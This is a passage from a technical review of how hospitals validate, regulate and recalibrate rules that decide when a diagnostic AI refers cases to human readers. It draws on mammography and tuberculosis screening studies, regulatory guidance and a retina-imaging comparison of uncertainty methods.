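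A threshold and a frozen rejector with a single output each have only one quantity to validate. A score-band rule can be harder to validate than either because it has two edges, and pairs of edges have no natural order from strict to lenient. With 20 possible positions for each edge, there are 400 pairs, and the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 895 error-free cases. The hospital can avoid this by fitting the band on other cases and testing only the final version. Alternatively, it can use part of its data to find a promising path through the pairs and the rest to test along that path.

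The guarantee has the same gaps for every rule. It covers the average retained case, so it does not protect a small group on which the AI performs badly. It also does not cover the people who read the referred cases.

### Where the burdens differ

The rules differ first in the data needed to build them. A plain threshold chosen to meet a limit on retained error needs no reader data. A learned rejector needs reader data for training, and the hospital cannot reuse those cases to test it. Simple rules that include the reader fall in between: CoDoC's developers say it typically needs a few hundred cases.

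Both rules need reader data for the referred cases, because the system error can't be measured without it. In the earlier example, the system made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 6.3%. Twenty of those errors were the reader's, and a test of only the retained cases would have missed them.

A frozen score makes the reader data cheaper to collect. If the candidate thresholds refer between 200 and 500 of the 1,000 cases, readers only have to judge the 500 with the highest scores, because none of the thresholds refers any of the others. The same is true of a frozen rejector. But if the hospital expects to refit its rejector, readers have to judge all 1,000 cases, because a later version might refer any of them. Screening programmes with double reading already have readers' decisions on record, but most other services would have to pay for them.

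Refitting makes the largest difference because a refitted rejector ranks the cases differently, so the earlier test no longer applies to it. If the hospital refits every three months for five years, it will test 20 versions. Dividing the 5% among them raises the requirement for each version from 299 error-free retained cases to 597. This assumes that nobody uses one test's results to design the next version; if developers do, the hospital needs fresh cases.

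When the readers change, the AI's error rate on retained cases stays the same under any frozen rule, but the system error changes, so the hospital has to measure it again. Theory is of little help here. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) analyses how to train rejectors for several readers, but it assumes a fixed population of cases, and its results do not cover changes in the readers' behaviour.

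### The cost of a rare disease

In breast cancer screening, 299 error-free cases prove very little. If 0.76% of the women who attend have cancer, an AI that cleared every woman would be wrong in only 0.76% of cases, and the hospital should expect only two or three cancers among 299 women.

A more useful limit applies to the cancers alone, for example that the AI clears at most 1% of them. The arithmetic is the same, but the hospital now needs a sample of 299 cancers, none of which the AI cleared. At a prevalence of 0.76%, that takes about 39,000 screens. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would need almost four years, plus follow-up time for missed cancers to come to light.

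The testing method matters much more at this scale. Choosing among 100 thresholds with the Bonferroni correction would take 757 cancers, or about 100,000 screens, whereas fixed-sequence testing still needs 39,000 screens. Relaxing the limit from 1% of cancers to 5% reduces the fixed-sequence requirement to 59 cancers, or about 7,800 screens.

Researchers can shorten the wait by collecting old exams from women known to have had cancer, which is how the German mammography study got 2,793 cancers in its external test. The hospital would still need ordinary exams to estimate the referral rate and the number of false alarms.

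A learned rejector makes the shortage of cancer cases worse because it learns when to refer them mainly from cases that either the AI or the reader got right, but not both. If the two disagree on a fifth of cancers, 299 cancers provide only about 60 such cases. The hospital also needs a second set of cancers to test the rejector.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI products agree later changes with it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), is not binding. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can make those changes without a new application. The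 FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025, with the same three parts for a plan.

Under the 2024 text, the test is whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The text has no separate rule for thresholds and does not favor simple models. Moving a threshold alters only one number, but it changes how many diseased patients the AI clears on its own, so it could easily meet that test.

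The FDA recommends that the manufacturer set acceptance criteria in advance, keep test data away from the developers and abandon any change that fails. If developers will reuse test data, the FDA wants to know how they will avoid overfitting to it. Fixed-sequence testing fits these recommendations well because the manufacturer must set the error limit and the order of thresholds before the test.

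A plan for moving a threshold would be shorter than one for refitting a rejector. The FDA expects plans to cover data management, retraining, performance testing and how updates reach users. The part on retraining would be almost empty for a threshold, but for a rejector it would have to explain what triggers retraining and how the developers will limit overfitting. The FDA does not rule out retraining. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings for a group of patients at particular sites. The manufacturer in that example needs a new application if it uses a different reference standard from the one in its plan.

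Plans can also allow different settings at different sites if the manufacturer states which local conditions justify them. But the plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital can change a threshold quickly only if the authorised product is designed to allow this.

The European Union's AI Act puts three relevant duties on providers of high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy and any changes planned in advance. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and override the systems, and that providers account for people's tendency to rely on them too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy.

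None of these articles sets an error limit, specifies how to choose a threshold or favours simple rules. A provider could try to meet them with a learned rejector, although Article 13 would probably be easier to satisfy with a one-line rule. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification under the Act if the provider planned them and included them in the first assessment.

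These duties do not yet apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments delaying them came into force in July 2026. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The compliance company Secure Privacy lists medical devices in the second group, so most diagnostic systems would have until August 2028.

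The United Kingdom has the least settled rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports change control plans and has published five guiding principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada. But UK law does not yet provide for them, and there is no formal guidance on which changes to an AI product are significant enough to need a new assessment.

The MHRA discussed this problem with manufacturers, clinicians and other experts in February 2026. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not official policy. Participants felt that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its significance, and that a change is more likely to be significant if it reduces human oversight or increases automation. On that view, raising a referral threshold so that the AI decides more cases alone could matter more than retraining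 a rejector without changing the referral rate. Participants also wanted manufacturers to track the combined effect of many small changes. Otherwise, a hospital that raised its threshold slightly every month could automate most of its work without any single change counting as significant.

### Rules that have reached patients

Most of the rules that have reached prospective trials are simple, although regulators may not prefer simple rules. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in the Swedish screening programme. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, an AI system gave each exam a risk score. One radiologist read the exams with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support.

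| MASAI results | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports 44% less reading work. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and HealthDay gives the sensitivity and specificity. The trial showed that using AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than a set margin. Although the trial included so many women, that result depends on only about 175 interval cancers.

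The MASAI trial tested a way of allocating the second reading. At least one radiologist read every exam, so the trial does not show that an AI can safely decide cases alone.

The trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, came closer. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy treated low-risk exams as normal without a radiologist reading them, while two radiologists read the others with AI support. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. However, the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto says this met the trial's noninferiority test, but according to the abstract on cancer.fr, it did not.

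Both changes came from conventional digital mammography, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 1.3% more of them. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, detection and recall were stable while the workload fell by 65.5%.

According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, every exam went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. This design protected the women and let the researchers compare the strategies on the same exams, but the trial did not observe what happens when nobody reads the low-risk exams. The AI strategy also combined two changes: it cleared low-risk exams without a radiologist and added AI support on the rest. Clearing exams without a radiologist cannot by itself find more cancers than reading all of them, so the extra detections must have come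 from the AI support. MASAI's gain in detection has the same ambiguity. Both trials used Transpara, a ScreenPoint product.

Radiologists have also used a score-band rule in routine screening, though not in a randomised trial. Vara (2026) calls the approach "decision referral". *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed its use at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Under the national guideline, two radiologists still read each exam, so the AI did not decide any exam alone. The radiologists could choose when to use the AI, which may have affected the results.

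Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed the studies published up to the end of 2025, before the Córdoba results. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not to replace the radiologist. Across 14 studies, the AI's average AUC was 0.89, but they estimate it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new programme. They therefore recommend that every programme validate the AI locally before using it.

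Automation has gone further in reading chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes the report itself when it finds no abnormality and leaves every other image to a radiologist.

Triage products like these apply their cut-offs to a score for disease or abnormality, not to an uncertainty score. The difference matters most when the AI is confident that a woman has cancer. If it gives an exam a disease score of 0.98, the softmax uncertainty is only 0.04, so under an uncertainty threshold the AI would recall the woman on its own. Under the Swedish and Spanish rules, two radiologists would read that exam. These rules let the AI make at most one kind of decision alone, that an exam is normal, so a hospital mainly has to check for missed disease. The trials are good evidence for a single cut-off, but not for the uncertainty threshold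 that most of the machine-learning studies tested.

No prospective trial of a learned rejector appears to have been published. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues described their study, which used existing readings, as the first to evaluate learned deferral on real medical data with human annotations. That claim may be too strong, since Dvijotham and colleagues had already fitted their simpler rule using recorded clinical decisions, but it indicates that the method is far from a trial.

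Clinical language models are at an even earlier stage. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested whether such models answer, request more information or pass a case to a clinician, using only synthetic cases. It could not score the referrals as right or wrong, because no clinically validated standard exists for when a model should refer. A prospective trial could avoid this problem by measuring patient outcomes, as MASAI did with interval cancers.

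## Resetting the rule when equipment, software or population changes

Supporters of a single threshold say that when new equipment, software or patients shift an AI system's scores, the hospital only has to change one number. Breast cancer and tuberculosis researchers have tested this claim on real images, in a few cases while a service was running.

Almost all of their thresholds apply to a disease score. When the score is high enough, the programme recalls a woman for further tests or sends a person's sputum to a laboratory. The results show how easy it is to reset one number, but they are only indirect evidence about thresholds on uncertainty.

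### When a new threshold helps

Suppose an AI system scores 1,000 mammograms, ten of which show cancer, and the hospital flags every exam that scores above 0.4. If the hospital then buys scanner A, every score rises by 0.2. If it buys scanner B instead, the distribution of scores stays the same, but the AI no longer detects some of the cancers.

| Score | Exams | Cancers, old scanner | Cancers, scanner B |
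|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 301 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 6 | 3 |

The next table shows what happens at different thresholds.

| Scanner | Threshold | Exams flagged | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.4 | 99 | 9 of 10 |
| A | 0.4 | 400 | 10 of 10 |
| A | 0.6 | 99 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 0.4 | 99 | 5 of 10 |
| B | 0.2 | 400 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 0 | 1,000 | 10 of 10 |

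With scanner A, the old threshold flags four times as many exams, and changing it to 0.6 flags the same 99 exams as before. The hospital can find the new threshold without knowing which patients have cancer, by choosing the value that again flags 9.9% of exams.

With scanner B, the hospital still flags 9.9% of exams, so nothing seems wrong, but the AI now misses five cancers instead of one. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 quadruples the work, and the AI still misses two cancers. No threshold restores the old performance, because the AI no longer ranks the exams well enough. The hospital has to retrain or replace the model, or stop using it with that scanner.

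### New mammography equipment

A screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, came close to the first case. Researchers ran a commercial AI system on 55,916 past exams from a scanner model on which it had never been tested. At the supplier's standard threshold of 0.11, the AI would have recalled nearly half of the women. But it ranked the exams well (AUC 0.95), so a different threshold could help. The supplier received 16,204 exams, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and calculated a local threshold of 0.29.

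At that threshold, the AI's monthly recall rate jumped from 8.3–13.2% to 23.8–38.6% whenever a scanner received a software upgrade. The AI had not changed, and the radiologists who read the exams first recalled about as many women as before. The supplier therefore set two thresholds, 0.27 for exams before the upgrade and 0.43 for those after it. To do so, it needed 35 extra exams with cancer, because too few dated from after the upgrade.

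| Grampian, 45,444 test exams | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, standard threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| AI, local thresholds | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First reader | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

The new thresholds removed almost three-quarters of the recalls but missed 21 of the 298 cancers the AI had flagged before. The AI still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, and the UK standard is a recall rate below 9%. Resetting the thresholds took two rounds and required a large set of exams with known outcomes and the supplier's help.

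Such upgrades are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024. The seven models each ran between two and seven software versions, making 36 combinations in all. Some sites also had their own image processing, and some Siemens machines used up to 150% of the standard X-ray dose. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it shows how varied the conditions are but not how many combinations would need their own threshold.

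Separate thresholds for each machine help only if the AI ranks each machine's images well. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss exams from three makes of machine. The AI's median score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. They chose thresholds that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first a single threshold for all three makes and then one for each.

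| Machine | Threshold: shared → own | Exams flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23 → 37 | 23.5% → 12.9% | 90.5% → 87.8% |
| GE | 23 → 30 | 22.7% → 17.2% | 90.5% → 90.5% |
| Philips | 23 → 16 | 5.0% → 8.4% | 65.7% → 77.1% |
| All | | 18.6% → 12.7% | 83.8% → 85.4% |

Overall, the AI flagged almost a third fewer exams and caught slightly more cancers. On the Philips machines, it still missed nearly a quarter of the cancers, even with a threshold chosen for those machines, while the radiologists missed 6%. The comparison favours the radiologists, since the study counted only cancers that they had found or that came to light within a year. But Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same exams, which favours the AI. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips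 images, and they suggest that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some machines.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish exams, and all three ranked Philips images better than GE images. The problem therefore does not lie in the Philips images alone, and a hospital can't assume that a machine that works well with one AI product will work well with another.

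Schurz and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a hospital sets its threshold on unrepresentative exams. For each system, they set the threshold to match the radiologists' cancer detection rate in an unrepresentative group, then applied that threshold to the intended population. The table shows the range across the three systems, relative to a threshold set on exams from the intended population.

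| Threshold set on | Applied to | Cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images | Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Women aged 40–49 | Women of all screening ages | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| All but the densest breasts | All women | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |

The last row shows that checking only the AUC can miss a problem with the threshold. Leaving out the few women with the densest breasts hardly changed the AUC, but it lowered the threshold enough to cause about a third more false positives.

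A hospital can reset the rule using a sample of the right exams instead of a complete record. Schurz and colleagues took the 867 exams with cancer from 2017 and 4,334 healthy ones, and reweighted them to match the true share of cancers. The estimates were close to those from all of that year's roughly 40,900 exams. Sampling saves a lot of computing and storage, although the hospital still has to find every cancer.

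### Resetting before the diagnoses arrive

A hospital can measure its referral or recall rate from the scores alone, on the day it takes the images. About 1,500 cases are enough to measure a referral rate of 20% to within 2 percentage points. Measuring the error rate takes much longer, because someone has to find out which patients were ill.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's trial run in London. The team chose its first thresholds from exams taken around 2016 and started running the AI in late 2023. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling far more women than intended. The outcomes were not yet known, so the team reset the thresholds using two rates instead. The AI's recall rate could be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted share of exams needing a third opinion had to stay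 below 2.5 times its level without AI.

| | AI recall rate, before → after | First reader's recall rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% → 6.7% | 3.8% → 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% → 10.0% | 5.3% → 4.7% |

The first service just met the recall target. One adjustment was not enough for the second, whose recall rate was still 5.3 points above its first reader's. Recall rates also varied considerably from week to week, so two weeks of data are an unreliable basis for a threshold.

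The AI seems to have kept ranking exams well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data when the team counted only cancers found at screening. But the trial run included 73 cancers, too few to show whether the new thresholds made the AI miss more. The team believes that a new threshold can correct for moderate changes and that large changes in imaging may require retraining, though it did not test where the limit lies. Newer scanners probably caused part of the change. In Google's older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the model used in Grampian and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

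Restoring an old referral rate can also be a mistake. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that the AI flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. It then flags 18% of all patients. If the hospital starts serving a sicker population in which 20% have the disease, the same threshold flags 26%, as it should. A hospital that raised the threshold to get back to 18% would miss some of the additional patients with the disease.

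The AI's scores cannot show whether the machine or the population has changed, but comparing them with the readers' decisions can help. In Grampian, the first readers' recall rate hardly moved when the AI's jumped, which suggested that the images had changed rather than the women being screened. The comparison is less clear if the readers' behaviour changes too, as in London, where they had become more reluctant to recall women since 2016.

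Even when a hospital sets the threshold using diagnosed cancers, the result depends on how long it waits for diagnoses. In the Swedish data, radiologists had flagged 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the exam, but only 54% of those diagnosed within 36 months. With the shorter wait, most of the known cancers are ones the radiologists found, so an AI set to match their sensitivity needs a very low threshold and raises many false alarms. Schurz and colleagues therefore recommend three years of follow-up, but the scanner may well have been upgraded again by then.

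### New versions of the AI

Scores can also change when the supplier updates the AI software. CAD4TB, a program from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of the program on the X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa. Laboratory tests had found tuberculosis in 99 of these people.

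| Version | AUC | Median score | People sent for testing at threshold 40 | Tuberculosis cases missed at threshold 40 | Threshold closest to the radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 28 | 27.0% | 20.2% | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 35 | 45.9% | 11.1% | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 11 | 10.3% | 33.3% | 20 |

The versions were about equally accurate, but a programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have missed 33 cases instead of 11. With the thresholds in the last column, all three versions found between 80% and 83% of cases, but version 7 would have sent 33.5% of people for testing, compared with 23.7% for version 6.

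The study is probably biased towards version 5. People without symptoms gave sputum only if version 5 had scored them above 25, so the study could miss cases that version 5 scored low, and it did not count them as correct detections when later versions flagged them.

*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared versions 6 and 7 of the software on 6,524 people from South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis. Version 7 was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83, but the threshold it needed to find 90% of cases varied more between machines. Across five X-ray systems, that threshold ranged from 7 to 39 for version 7 and from 51 to 54 for version 6. Some of this variation is chance, since one system had only 17 cases. Half of version 6's scores also fell between 45 and 61, so the same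 difference between machines would look smaller on its scale.

The same data include a group for whom no threshold worked well. Tuberculosis can scar the lungs, and among people who had had the disease before, the AUC of version 7 was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for everyone else. The World Health Organization (WHO) wants such a test to reach 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In people with earlier tuberculosis, the sensitivity target required a threshold of about 38 and the specificity target one of about 61. A programme could give this group its own threshold, but it would have to choose which target to miss. For everyone else the two thresholds were 16 and 21, so the software came close to meeting both targets.

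A supplier can keep the scale steady and still change which cases score highly. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, the program used in the MASAI trial, on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. The share with the top score of 10 barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.7%. Among the 737 cancers found at screening, the share with that score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, a clear improvement overall, though not for every woman.

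| | Rose to the top score | Fell from the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 23 | 24 |

Under a rule like MASAI's, the update would have given 81 of these women a second radiologist and taken one away from 35. No new threshold would select the same women as before. An update like this is therefore closer to refitting a learned rejector than to moving a threshold, and the old version's passing test results do not apply to the new one.

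### How tuberculosis programmes choose a threshold

Tuberculosis programmes have had to reset the threshold routinely because the same software serves very different populations. The Stop TB Partnership's training course *Introduction to Threshold Selection* describes four strategies.

| Strategy | How it works | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Keep a threshold from the supplier, a published study or earlier experience | None |
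| Reactive adjustment | Move the threshold in small steps when results are poor | Scores and laboratory results from routine work |
| Iterative calibration | Analyse the data in rounds until the programme meets a chosen target | The same, with more statistical skill |
| Full calibration study | Test a representative sample, then choose | Scores and laboratory results for everyone in the sample |

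The fourth strategy comes from WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021). In its standard version, a programme takes these steps:

1. It decides where and for whom it will use the software, and recruits people from that population.
2. It records each person's age, HIV status, earlier tuberculosis and similar details.
3. It takes an X-ray of everyone and records the software's score.
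4. It tests everyone's sputum, whatever the score.
5. It calculates the sensitivity, specificity and cost at each possible threshold, and picks one.

The fourth step is the most expensive, but if the programme tested only people with high scores, it would never learn how many tuberculosis cases the software had scored low. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* also recommends testing people with low scores in pilot studies.

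The number of tuberculosis cases needed depends on the expected sensitivity, S, and on how precisely the programme wants to measure it. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way, it is

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / 0.05²

which comes to 138 cases for a sensitivity of 90% and 246 for 80%. If 2% of the population has tuberculosis, finding 138 cases means testing 6,900 people. At 0.5% it means testing 27,600. A programme that wants a separate threshold for people with HIV needs enough cases in that group as well.

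WHO also allows a cheaper design that uses old records from 138 people known to have tuberculosis and 138 known not to. Patients in clinic records are often sicker than people found by screening, so this design may overstate how well the software will work in the field. Delft Imaging offers a one-time analysis of up to 200 X-rays, half of them from people with tuberculosis, to programmes that buy through the Partnership's supply arm. With 100 tuberculosis cases, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

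A programme may also be unable to change the threshold on its own. According to the Stop TB Partnership, only the manufacturer can change the threshold inside the software. A hospital in the same position can't change its threshold quickly, however simple the rule is, and a medical product's change control plan may limit changes further.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker method that Médecins Sans Frontières tried in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before the team started using the CAD4TB software, its radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for laboratory tests. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have matched the radiologists' rate. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to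 miss fewer cases.

The laboratory could handle about 30 samples a day from up to 87 people screened, or about 35%. After two weeks, the software had sent 33 of 88 people for testing, or 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. With so little data, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 28% to 48%. The change still worked out well, with the software sending 32.6% of 7,994 people for testing over the next eight months.

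By then the team also had laboratory results. Among people who scored from 28 to 31, only 7 of 473 tests were positive. The team raised the threshold to 32, which on past data would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, about a quarter. Staff had at first resisted making the screening less sensitive, but the results for each score range helped persuade them. Interviews suggested that being able to adjust the threshold made staff more confident in the software.

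After the last change, the share of screened people who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Missing seven cases would explain a fall of only about 0.1 percentage points, so most of the fall must have another cause, perhaps that fewer people with tuberculosis came. Carnimeo and colleagues could not determine the cause, because people who scored below the threshold had a laboratory test only if they had symptoms. For the same reason, the 340 cases do not include people without symptoms who scored below 28.

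The Manila team could safely judge whether to raise its threshold because it had already tested the people the change would affect. It had much less evidence about lowering it. A hospital that refers uncertain cases to readers has the same problem. Raising its threshold would let the AI decide more cases, and readers have already reviewed those cases. If the hospital considers lowering the threshold because the AI may be making too many mistakes, it would be referring cases that no reader has reviewed. Routine data can therefore support letting the AI decide more cases, but they rarely show that it already decides too many. The hospital can correct this by also sending readers a random sample of the cases the AI decides.

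### Resetting other kinds of rule

A shift that is harmless for a disease score can disrupt a threshold on uncertainty. With the softmax score, an uncertainty threshold of 0.4 refers cases with disease scores between 0.2 and 0.8. If a new scanner adds 0.1 to every disease score, the same cases now score between 0.3 and 0.9. The referred band is always centred on 0.5, so the hospital would have to refer everything between 0.1 and 0.9 to include them all. That band also contains every exam that used to score between 0 and 0.2, which is most exams in breast screening.

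Another simple repair is to subtract 0.1 from the disease scores before calculating the uncertainty, which would make the old threshold work again. The hospital can estimate the 0.1 without knowing patients' diagnoses by comparing typical scores on the two scanners, provided that similar patients use both.

A score-band rule still works after the same shift if the hospital moves both edges up by 0.1. To find the new edges, the hospital has to match both the previous referral rate and the previous share of cases below the lower edge, because many different bands give the same referral rate.

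Learned rejectors differ in how easily they can be reset. Rules like Wundram and Baumgartner's need retraining after even a small change in the readers' workload. If a hospital uses a rejector that scores cases for a frozen AI, like those of Soen and colleagues, it can restore the old referral rate the same day it changes its scanner by ranking the new cases on the rejector's output, and it doesn't need diagnoses for those cases.

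After adjusting a plain threshold, a hospital can check whether it still sends readers the right cases by using new cases with known diagnoses to test whether the score still ranks the AI's errors. Checking a learned rejector also requires readers' decisions on those cases, because the rejector estimates how the AI compares with the readers. If the supplier updates the AI, the rejector keeps predicting the old model's mistakes.

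## Do learned rules fit too closely to their training sites and readers?

A learned rejector picks up patterns from particular images and readers, so it can fail when either changes. Critics consider this its main weakness. An uncertainty threshold doesn't model readers, so it can't become outdated when they change, but the uncertainty score still comes from a network trained on one set of images.

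### Seven methods on the same retina images

Wundram and Baumgartner made the most direct comparison of uncertainty scores and learned rules. They used 101,442 retina photographs, about 3% of them showing glaucoma, and kept a tenth for testing. They expected uncertainty scores to work better on altered images, because learned rules pick up patterns specific to their training data.

Both learned rules tested have a "refer" output. The one-stage rule trains this output together with the diagnosis. The two-stage rule first trains an ensemble, then trains a small network that uses the ensemble's outputs and two measures of its uncertainty to diagnose or refer each case. The five uncertainty methods were softmax, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian neural network and SWAG. SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights a network passes through during training, then draws ten networks from that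 curve and measures how much they disagree.

The researchers blurred the test images or added random noise, at five strengths each, to imitate a change of site. On the retained images, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on diseased eyes and the accuracy on healthy ones. If a rule refers the right images, balanced accuracy rises as the rule refers more.

| Method | Original images | Altered images |
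|---|---|---|
| One-stage learned rule | Rose up to about 15% referral, then fell | A setting meant to increase referrals sometimes reduced them |
| Two-stage learned rule | Rose up to about 40% referral, then fell | Fell at every referral rate when images were noisy |
| Softmax | Rose | Unreliable on noisy images |
| SWAG | Rose | Rose; the best of the seven |
| Bayesian network | Rose | Rose, but with tiny scores |
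| Monte Carlo dropout | Fell throughout | The worst uncertainty method |

Blurring the images made little difference to most methods. Noise reduced performance more, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended. The study therefore supports some uncertainty scores over two learned rules, but Monte Carlo dropout performed badly even on the original images.

### Why the learned rules were hard to set

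For each learned rule, the researchers trained ten models with different cost settings. Small changes in the setting caused large changes in the referral rate, and the researchers struggled to find any settings that gave high rates.

The two-stage rule's training formula suggests a reason. For a single case, the loss is

loss = −log p(y) − β × log p(refer)

This is Mozannar and Sontag's loss with a constant, β, in place of the term for whether the reader was right. By the same algebra as before, the ideal rule refers a case when the AI's chance of being right is at most β, so the cost setting is a confidence threshold chosen before training. If the network is at least 95% confident about most images, nearly all of the change in referral rate happens as β moves from 0.95 to 1. An ordinary threshold is also hard to set when scores are crowded together, but a hospital can find the value it needs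 by sorting the scores, without training another model.

The formula also shows that neither learned rule was trained on any reader's answers, so neither could learn what a reader is good at. In Madras and colleagues' terms, both were forms of rejection rather than deferral. The results show how well two learned ways of judging the AI's own uncertainty work on new images, but they are not evidence about whether learned rules fit too closely to readers.

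### The habit of referring glaucoma

The two-stage rule mostly referred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the AI would have diagnosed them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner call this a shortcut. The ensemble behind the rule performed poorly on glaucoma, so the rule may have learned to refer images that looked like glaucoma rather than images likely to be misdiagnosed.

Suppose the test includes 100 eyes with glaucoma, and the AI detects 44 of them, about what the two-stage model achieved without referral. If the rule refers 50 of these eyes, including 40 that the AI would have detected, the AI detects only four of the 50 that remain. A reader who detects 90% of glaucoma finds 45 of the referred cases, so the system finds 49 in total. If the rule had instead referred 50 of the cases the AI missed, the system would have found 89.

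The habit is wasteful, but it may be less dangerous than the scores on retained images suggest. Screening programmes often want a person to check every suspicious exam, as in the Swedish and Spanish mammography trials. The greater danger is glaucoma that the AI misses and does not refer.

The researchers argue that uncertainty methods avoid such shortcuts because training does not depend on how the uncertainty will later be used. This is true of the referral decision, but the diagnosis can still rely on a shortcut, as it did in the chest X-ray model that used tubes to recognise fluid around the lung. When this happens, the shortcut also affects the uncertainty score.

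### Scores too close together

The uncertainty methods had a different practical problem, in that a small change in the threshold sometimes made the system refer every image. The networks were overconfident, so most of the scores lay close to zero. The Bayesian network's scores were so small that setting its referral rate precisely would have required thresholds that differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. The researchers considered such fine steps impractical and did not test them.

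A hospital could make these numbers easier to read by replacing each score with its rank among past cases. An image with a score of 0.00031 might then be described as "more uncertain than 80% of past images". This keeps the cases in the same order but does not make the rule more stable. If hundreds of images have almost the same score, a slight change in the camera can still move them all across the threshold.

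### When the diagnosis itself fails

The researchers also tested a real change of equipment, using retina photographs from the Indian collection Chákṣu, taken with a camera that had not contributed to the training data.

| Method | Glaucoma detected: original → new camera | Healthy eyes cleared: original → new camera |
|---|---|---|
| One-stage learned rule | 64.3% → 58.3% | 85.0% → 51.3% |
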